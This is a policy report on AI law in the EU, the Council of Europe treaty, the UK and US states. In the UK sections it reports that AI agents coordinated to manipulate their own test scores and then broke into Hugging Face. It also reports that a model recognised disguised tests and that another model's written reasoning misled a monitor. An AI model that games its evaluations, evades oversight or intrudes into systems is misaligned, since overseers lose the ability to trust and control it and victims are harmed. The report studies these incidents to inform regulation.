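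The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have covered claims that a company or person had been at fault, and claimants would have had to prove different things than under the first law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

| | Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
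|---|---|---|
| Fault | The claimant need not prove it | The claimant had to prove it, though a court could presume it if the defendant withheld evidence about a high-risk system |
| Defect | The claimant must prove it, but a court can presume it in some cases | The claimant did not have to prove one |
| Harm | Death, injury, or damage to private property or data | Any harm that national law compensates |
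| Cause | The defect caused the harm; a court can sometimes presume this | The AI's output caused the harm; a court could presume that the fault had led to the output |

Suppose diagnostic software misses a patient's tumour. Under the Product Liability Directive, she must show that the software was defective and that the defect made her illness worse. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the maker refuses. It will also presume one if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely for the court to presume it. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption.

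The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could supply some of those safety rules, but they do not start for medical software until August 2028. The delay may also make some compensation claims harder.

The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination, purely financial loss or a breach of privacy in itself. A woman whose photograph Grok altered could claim under the directive only if she had suffered harm that it covers, such as medically recognised psychological harm. An applicant whom a hiring program rejected because of her sex could not claim under it.

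The withdrawn directive might have helped that applicant. If she had shown that the program's maker skipped its bias checks and that the program's ranking cost her the job, a court could have presumed that the missing checks affected the ranking, without her having to explain how the program worked. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination. But a claim against the program's maker depends largely on national law, which may require her to prove every step herself.

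### Italy's own AI law

Italy also became the first EU country with a broad AI law of its own. Law 132/2025 took effect on 10 October 2025. It expressly adds no new duties for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. Instead, it regulates people and institutions that use AI:

- Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI.
- Lawyers and other professionals must tell clients when they use it, and employers must tell workers.
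- Doctors and judges remain responsible for their decisions.

The law names two existing agencies, one for digital government and one for cybersecurity, as Italy's AI authorities.

It also created a crime relevant to cases like Grok's. Anyone who harms a person by spreading AI-made or AI-altered images, video or voice recordings of them without consent can face one to five years in prison. The material must be able to deceive people into thinking it is genuine. On X, the request to undress someone was often visible above the picture, so a defendant could argue that nobody would have believed the picture was genuine.

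### The reach of older laws

Existing authorities can act quickly because they already have staff and legal powers. The Garante took ten days to act against ChatGPT, whereas the AI Office got its first enforcement powers more than five years after the AI Act was proposed. In August 2024 the DPC asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' data to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case closed the following month, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*.

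Regulators can also prevent harm by raising objections before a product changes. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, including messages from people who did not know an agent was involved. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that the companies had promised not to do this. The DPC got this promise without a fine, but it will have to check that the companies keep it.

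These powers depend on a connection to personal data, a platform or an injured person. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might have learned the relevant knowledge from scientific papers that contain little personal data. The Garante could still order its developer to provide a missing privacy notice or legal basis for processing data, but the developer could comply without removing the dangerous capability. Platform law might not apply if the model ran on its own website.

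If OpenAI's models had reached personal data during their break-in at Hugging Face, the GDPR could have required Hugging Face to report the breach and explain its own security, even though it was the victim. Hugging Face could not have sought compensation under the Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can claim.

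## The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Unlike data protection and product liability law, it starts from human rights in general and places its duties on governments instead of companies. As of late October 2026, it had not entered into force because only the EU had ratified it.

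The treaty aims to make activities throughout an AI system's life "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2024). It requires states to apply their existing human rights duties to AI, according to the official explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), and creates no new human rights.

### Principles, remedies and risks

States must implement seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The drafters kept these general so that each country could fit them into its own legal system.

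The treaty's duties on remedies are more specific. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that the system and its use are documented and that the responsible authorities can see the documents. Where appropriate, the people affected must also get enough of this information to contest a decision that the system made or heavily influenced. They must also be able to complain to an authority.

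Under Article 16, states must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI. These measures must reflect how severe and likely the harm is, continue throughout the system's life and, where appropriate, include testing before first use. The AI Act bans specific practices, whereas the treaty only requires each state to consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

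Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can count its existing laws towards compliance. This flexibility was deliberate. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2020 feasibility study that gave three reasons for preferring broad principles: detailed rules might be premature, more states would accept broad principles, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

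Stoyanova argues that the treaty's general duties are not necessarily weaker than the AI Act's, even though the treaty has no list of high-risk uses. The argument is strongest for the Council of Europe's own members, because the European Court of Human Rights already enforces their human rights duties. A country without such a court would have more freedom to decide that its existing laws are good enough.

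### How far the treaty reaches companies

The treaty fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. If a city hires a firm to run software that checks benefit claims, the treaty still applies. The dispute was over how the treaty should treat all other companies.

The first drafts, from 2022 and early 2023, applied to both public and private actors and gave individuals concrete rights, including access to records and review by a human. Stoyanova compared the published versions and found that the July 2023 draft had dropped the direct rules for companies and most of these rights. The final text turns the remaining rights into duties of states. For example, the right to know that one is dealing with a machine became a duty of governments to "seek to ensure" that people are told, as appropriate for the context.

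The negotiators reached a stalemate in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). They wanted the treaty to cover companies only in countries that opted in. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that the Commission was concerned about human rights in the private sector but was prepared to let countries opt out.

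As an observer, the United States had no vote, but it had a strong position because the Europeans wanted its support. Squire Patton Boggs (2024) points out that the country is home to the leading AI companies. Without the United States, a treaty that covered companies would have had limited effect on the largest ones, most of which are based there.

Under the compromise in Article 3, every state must "address risks and impacts" from private companies but can choose how. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to the companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration later.

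For the second option, the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures, so a government could try to satisfy the treaty with company pledges like those the White House collected in 2023. It would have to argue that the pledges address risks to human rights, but no court could reject that argument. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice, since even a state that chooses the first has wide freedom in how it regulates.

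Critics thought this conceded too much. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* described states as free to "pick and choose". This description is slightly too harsh on the final wording, which does not let a state ignore companies altogether, as an opt-in would have.

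It is difficult to establish how much of this was due to the United States. The drafting group's talks were confidential, and the secretariat told Stoyanova in 2025 that individual states' positions were not public. The direct rules for companies had also disappeared six months before the stalemate. Civil society groups could attend the main sessions but not the drafting group. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* cites anonymous sources who suggested that US pressure led to the groups' exclusion. The committee's chair defended the confidentiality, saying that delegates need to be able to take positions without being quoted.

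### National security, defence and research

States do not have to apply the treaty to AI that protects their national security interests. The talks were confidential, and the published documents do not identify the governments that pressed for this exemption. A coalition of civil society groups called for a treaty without any national security exemption, according to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network.

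Their concern is serious because people rarely learn that an intelligence agency has used AI to watch them, so they have little chance of challenging it, and each government makes the initial judgement of what its national security requires. However, the treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers systems built for both purposes when an authority uses them for police work. Even exempt activities must respect international human rights law. The AI Act also excludes national security, so the treaty does not fill that gap in EU law.

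The treaty excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

The treaty's research exemption covers AI systems that nobody can use yet, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The AI Act's exemption instead depends on whether a test takes place in "real-world conditions", so the developer's plans would matter less under the treaty's wording. If models escaped during a test and exposed people's private data, as could have happened in the breaches of July 2026, the treaty's exemption would probably not apply. Even then, the treaty would place duties only on a government that had ratified it, not on the developer.

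### Who has signed and ratified

The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the treaty in late October 2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The Council of Europe (2026) gave the same total when Albania signed in June.

| Group | Signatories | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The EU as a whole | 15 May 2026 |
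| Council of Europe members outside the EU | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, UK | None |
| Other countries | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |

Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. The EU is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the second row of the table.

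The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which begins with the fifth ratification. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

The EU signed the convention on the day it opened for signature. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen welcomed this by saying "Europe's AI Act is going global", according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*. In June 2025, the Commission proposed that the EU complete the process of joining the convention. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the convention in Chișinău on 15 May 2026.

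The EU chose the stricter option for companies and declared it would carry out the treaty through the AI Act. If the treaty took effect in May 2027, it would bind the EU seven months before the AI Act's duties for hiring tools and other listed high-risk uses begin. The EU could cite data protection law and the bans and disclosure rules that already apply, but the AI Act, its main instrument for meeting the treaty's risk duties, would not yet fully apply.

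The United States also signed on the first day, but has not ratified the treaty or declared how it would deal with companies. If it ratified, it could limit some of its obligations under a clause that lets federal countries reserve the right to apply the treaty in a way that fits their division of powers. The federal government would still have to comply, but on matters that belong to the states it would only have to inform them of the treaty's provisions and encourage them to act.

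The five countries that threatened in January 2024 not to sign the treaty have all since signed it, but none has ratified it, so its duties do not yet bind them. The Europeans accepted weaker rules on companies to win these signatures.

### Reports instead of fines

Once the treaty is in force, each party has two years from joining to report on what it has done to apply it, and must then report at regular intervals. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of government representatives, which can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes. Parties that disagree must negotiate or find another peaceful solution.

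The Conference cannot fine a government or a company, and the treaty has no court of its own. The Conference's members also have a reason to be lenient with each other, since each will have to present its own report.

Closer supervision is left to each country, which must have at least one independent body with enough powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. For a country that has never had an AI regulator, this may be the most demanding duty in the treaty. Many EU countries missed the AI Act's deadline for naming authorities, even though the Commission could take them to court. Governments may be even slower to meet the treaty's requirement, which carries no such threat.

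The European Court of Human Rights cannot enforce the AI treaty directly, but it often draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. Stoyanova argues that the AI treaty's principles could also guide it. For example, if the court ruled that the right to privacy requires a meaningful explanation of an automated decision, that ruling would bind the government that lost the case, unlike the Conference's recommendations. But such cases take years, and the court has no authority over the United States, Japan or Canada.

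### The HUDERIA method

To help countries carry out the treaty's duty to assess risks to human rights, the Council of Europe has produced a method called HUDERIA, based on a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the general method with more detailed lists of risk factors. Both governments and companies can use HUDERIA. It is voluntary, and countries can meet the treaty's requirements with another method.

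HUDERIA has four parts: an analysis of the system and its context, consultation with the people affected, a fuller assessment of the risks, and a plan to reduce them. The first part, known as COBRA, also covers whether AI is a suitable solution.

Suppose a city wants to use software to flag suspicious housing benefit claims, and plans to suspend payments while it investigates. The city has 40,000 claimants, and a trial suggests that the software would wrongly flag 2% of them, or 800 households. The city would first describe the software, its training data and the people it could affect. It would then judge the possible harm on four variables.

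| Variable | What the city might find |
|---|---|
| Scale: how serious is the harm? | A household may be unable to pay its rent |
| Scope: how many people does it affect, and who are they? | 800 households, some with disabled members or young children |
| Reversibility: can the city undo it? | It can repay the money, but may be unable to reverse an eviction |
| Probability: how likely is it? | High, if the training data comes from investigations that concentrated on a few poor districts |

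These answers justify a thorough assessment. A program that only sorted the city's post would need little further review. The city would next talk to claimants and tenants' groups, who might point out that many people miss official letters because they move often, a problem that no test of the software would reveal. The final plan could require a caseworker to confirm each suspicion before payments stop, give claimants the reasons and a quick way to complain, and set a date to check the results. The city would repeat the analysis if the software or its use changed.

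HUDERIA goes further than the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment in some ways, particularly in consulting the people affected. But users can apply only the parts they want, so a city that is short of time can skip the consultation. Although HUDERIA's questions are good, users face no penalty for ignoring the answers.

### What the treaty adds to EU law

The treaty will change little from day to day inside the EU, because companies and authorities there already face the AI Act's more detailed duties and its fines. It does limit future amendments to the AI Act somewhat, since the EU could not abolish its protections against harmful AI without breaking an international commitment. However, another delay to the high-risk rules would probably be compatible with the treaty.

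The treaty's potential value is outside the EU. The AI Act does not generally protect a Ukrainian whose own government uses AI to decide on a pension, or a job applicant in Uruguay. If their countries ratified the treaty, those governments would have to assess the risks of AI and offer a way to complain about human rights violations. A country that would never copy the AI Act's detailed product rules might accept these more general duties. That is a good argument for soft obligations, as long as they attract countries that would otherwise have none.

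The treaty does much less about the dangers of frontier models. It has no equivalent of the EU's duties to test whether models can help with biological weapons or to secure model weights. A state could address those risks as threats to human rights, but the treaty includes no guidance on how to do so.

GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* concludes that the treaty's future value depends on whether countries outside Europe ratify it. Entry into force alone would be weak evidence of success, because the three ratifications needed from member states could come from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are already preparing to apply the AI Act. If one more country also ratified, the treaty would become binding law, mostly in places that were already due to have stricter rules.

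## The United Kingdom: a testing institute without legal powers

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Existing regulators apply broad principles to AI in their own fields, and a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests frontier models with the developers' consent. In spring 2026 this arrangement let British officials test Anthropic's Mythos while the European Commission was still asking for access. Later that year Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI, which had no legal power to demand access.

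### Five principles and no AI law

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government chose this approach in a white paper, a formal statement of policy, in March 2023. It asked regulators to follow five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have harm put right

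The government did not write the principles into law. Each regulator would apply them with the powers it already had. The financial regulator would look at AI in lending, for example, and the medicines regulator at AI in medical devices.

A medicines regulator already knows how to judge a diagnostic tool and can start work without waiting for Parliament. But no regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model before somebody puts it to a particular use. Some uses also fall partly or wholly outside regulators' powers, as Ofcom found with the standalone Grok app. Westminster Brief records a parliamentary debate of December 2025 in which a former Ofcom employee argued that regulators can audit a service that people provide, but have no equivalent way to enforce the rules when an AI tool provides it.

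In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described AI regulation as fragmented. The committee wants a new oversight body with real powers over the entire AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026).

### From Bletchley to the missing AI bill

AISI grew out of a meeting in Downing Street in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

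By 2024 a committee of MPs had found that the institute could not get early access to some developers' models, despite the promises made at the summit. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the MPs wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused.

Labour went into the 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted by oliritchie in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). It won, and that July the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, mentioned legislation for the makers of those models. More than two years later, there was still no such law.

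Part of the reason was fear of slowing economic growth, according to a speaker in a House of Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker said that ministers cited Europe as a place where regulation had damaged innovation, and noted that they were willing to legislate on cybersecurity but not on AI safety. The EU's trouble with its high-risk rules gives some support to their caution. But Labour had promised a much narrower law than the AI Act, one that would have applied to a few very large companies and spared the small firms that struggle most with compliance. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that in October 2026 ministers still could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

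In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and less on bias. AISI has continued to study whether people can keep control of AI models, although its new name suggests a concern with human attackers. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that year that the dangers might also come "from the models themselves".

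### How AISI works

AISI is a research organisation inside the government, led by directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also advised the prime minister on AI. The institute began as a taskforce with £100 million of public money. The latest Budget provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. AISI will receive only part of that money.

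AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, who give it access, ideally before release. Its researchers then test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. They examine how it could be used in cyberattacks or to make biological or chemical weapons, and how it behaves when it has tools and little supervision. AISI gives its findings to the developer, who decides how to respond. The institute also publishes some results, but no law requires it to report on every model or to publish before a model goes on sale.

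AISI also tries to improve the tests that others run. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AISI published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models.

### Tests of Mythos and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in spring 2026 because the model could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company instead gave access to a small group of users, including AISI, as the law firm Wiggin explains. AISI found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had tested before.

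On 15 April two ministers passed this finding on to British companies in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They warned that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to improve their basic security in a separate letter to the *Financial Times*, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Companies therefore had a warning from a public body while most potential attackers still had no access to Mythos. The finding compares Mythos with earlier models, so it does not show that it could break into a well-defended company.

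AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026 concerned control. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of a letter from the institute to the prime minister, reports that Astra recognised that it was in a test in 85% of runs, even though the researchers had disguised the tests as ordinary work. Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but if a model behaves well in 100 runs and recognises the test in 85 of them, only the other 15 are good evidence of how it behaves when it does not detect a test.

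The letter also describes Astra's performance as a monitor whose task was to spot when another model had broken its rules.

| What Astra could see | Known violations it missed | Missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The other model's actions | 19% | 190 |
| The actions and the model's written reasoning | 51% | 510 |

The monitor performed much worse when given more information, possibly because the written reasoning contained plausible excuses that misled Astra. This is a problem for developers, who increasingly use other models to check a model's reasoning for misbehaviour.

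### The measures of October 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led MPs to ask whether voluntary promises were still enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, put that question to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in a House of Commons letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked what the reporting requirements were for such incidents.

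The government announced a set of measures on 12 October, which the Cabinet Office describes in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The most concrete was to extend two pilot projects in which officials used frontier models to defend government systems. The pilots had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses.

Most of the government's other commitments were to explore options. It would consider whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, and related rules could deal better with AI, including systems that escape human oversight. It would also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. AISI and the NCSC would study how to respond to an emergency involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the disasters governments usually prepare for. The government also promised to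 support AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems, but left the details for later.

The cyber bill is an awkward place for rules on frontier models. It tightens security requirements for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, extends them to data centres and IT providers, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report an attack by an escaped AI agent, but the company that built the agent might not have to unless Parliament extends the bill.

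Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. That is sensible advice, but a developer that ignored it would face no penalty under British AI law.

### Ten gaps

The day after the announcement, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI safety. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, including some about how they work with AISI, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

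The inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but stressed that the institute "is not a regulator". The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen if the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps, and the right-hand column gives an example of each.

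| Gap | What it can mean in practice |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Each company decides how much help with a biological weapon is too much |
| No statutory power to get access to models | AISI cannot test a model if the developer refuses |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Ministers may have to rely on a company's account of its own tests |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | A company can use a dangerous model itself for months before anyone outside examines it |
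| No duty to provide evidence of safety before release | A company can launch a model without justifying the decision to an authority |
| No mandatory incident reports | Officials may learn of an escaped agent from its victim |
| No power to restrict or stop a model | If AISI finds a serious danger, it can only try to persuade the developer |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded |
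| Inadequate liability and redress | A business that an agent has harmed may struggle to prove who was at fault |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | An engineer may risk dismissal by warning officials |

The EU has at least partly filled several of these gaps, including access and the power to stop a model, but it shares others, such as the lack of a common limit on risk.

The first gap may be the hardest to close. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The committee argues that a democratic government should make the decision, with scientific advice, and answer to Parliament for it. Voters could then replace the people who made the decision, though this would not remove the disagreement.

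### Five approaches to the risks

The committee proposed remedies for each gap and grouped possible approaches to AI risk into five categories. It thinks all five may be necessary.

- **Targeted rules** deal with known risks. A duty to report escaped agents would be one example.
- **A duty to prevent harm** would make developers responsible for dangers that lawmakers had not listed in advance.
- **Digital rights** would give individuals protections and remedies.
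- **Criminal law** would punish people who misuse models to cause harm.
- **International cooperation**, including a convention on AI safety, would address risks that cross borders.

Targeted rules, a general duty and criminal penalties each have a weakness on their own. Legislators tend to write targeted rules in response to the last incident. A general duty avoids this, but companies might not know what it required of them until a court decided a case. Criminal penalties can deter a fraudster but not an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems without being told to. The committee therefore asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, planned and new laws would work together, and for regulation flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

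It also recognised that British law has limited reach. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Chinese developers in particular are releasing more models that anyone can download, so a British order to stop one might have little effect. This is a better argument for international agreements than for doing nothing at home, because American developers want British customers and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

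### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The government published the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) the next day, and Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees.

The letter is mainly about AI companies using AI to build their next models. If a model helps make a better model, which then does more of the research on its own successor, progress could speed up. In its *Technical primer*, the AI Security Institute uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which this process needs no human intervention. It warns that faster progress could leave too little time to measure what models can do and to develop safeguards, though it adds that progress could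 also slow down.

According to ai-monitor, much of the letter's evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI said that each of its researchers now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, AI leads 26% of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR estimates from internal data that models are improving about twice as fast as a result. The first two figures measure how much work companies hand over to AI, not how useful that work is. METR's estimate is more relevant but harder for outsiders to check.

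Human supervision has not kept up. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people looked at roughly 50 of those. The letter also reports that in the July incident at OpenAI, around 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other coordinated for five days to manipulate their own test scores. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face reported the break-in.

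The directors said they were highly uncertain but concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by committee chair Liam Byrne (2026). They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

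Burnham answered on 30 November with four principles, or "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI must serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

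At home, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass the cyber bill. He told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Organisations may have become better at recognising such attacks, which could explain some of the rise, but so large an increase is hard to dismiss. The announcement still gave AISI no legal power to access models. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

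### Consent or compulsion

The best argument for voluntary access is that it has produced results. AISI tested Mythos when the European Commission could not, and its letter to Burnham used internal company data that outsiders rarely see. Developers may speak more freely to researchers who cannot fine them. An institute without a rulebook can also change its tests as soon as a new danger appears. Leung told The Star that she worried most about how slowly governments respond compared with the speed of the technology.

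Access that depends on goodwill can end at any time. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. By 12 October, after work with developers and the US government, the institute was testing the latest generation of models, which the government did not name. The interruption may therefore have been short, but even a short delay matters if it covers the weeks before release, when a test could still change the company's decision.

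Companies can also limit what evaluators publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may protect real secrets, but officials cannot always judge which ones do without a legal right to the full text.

Close relations also cause problems. Onwurah complained in September that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. This does not involve AISI directly, but AISI has a reason to avoid offending companies because it needs their permission to test their next models. The bluntness of the November letter suggests that AISI has so far resisted that pressure. Parliament has found it harder to question the institute itself. The Business and Trade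 Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained in September that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

The companies' own views weaken the argument that legal powers would destroy their trust. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading labs, including Anthropic, were worried about the pace of AI development and had said intervention was needed. They may not all have meant a power to stop their own models. But a developer that already shares its models with the institute would lose little under a law that required its competitors to do the same.

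Parliament could leave testing to AISI and give another body the power to demand access when a company refuses, so AISI would not have to become a regulator. Its researchers could then keep their working relationships with developers, and a refusal would have consequences. The EU has the opposite problem, since its AI Office has the legal power but few staff to do the testing. A power to stop a model would be harder to design, because companies would need to know in advance how much risk the government would accept.

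## The United States: state disclosure laws and federal control of releases

The United States has no federal law on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The federal government opposes most AI regulation, yet in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using. The European Commission has a similar power but had not used it by early December.

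### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though SB 315's main duties do not apply until 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share a core template.

The state disclosure laws apply to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would exceed the EU threshold but fall far below the American one. A model with a trillion parameters would exceed the American threshold at around 17 trillion tokens.

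Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue would be exempt from these duties, however capable its model.

The laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The list does not include large-scale manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice covers.

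AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the law, lists what a large developer must publish:

- a safety framework on ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased weights
- any material change to that framework, with a justification, within 30 days
- a report with each new frontier model that summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved

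The company also sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses, and report incidents.

New York and Illinois copied these duties almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differ from California's law mainly in their deadlines, penalties and checks.

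| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
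| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers face them.

### Binding companies to their own frameworks

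A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to follow it is itself a violation. This is the biggest change from the voluntary commitments that the White House collected in 2023, which companies could break without legal liability.

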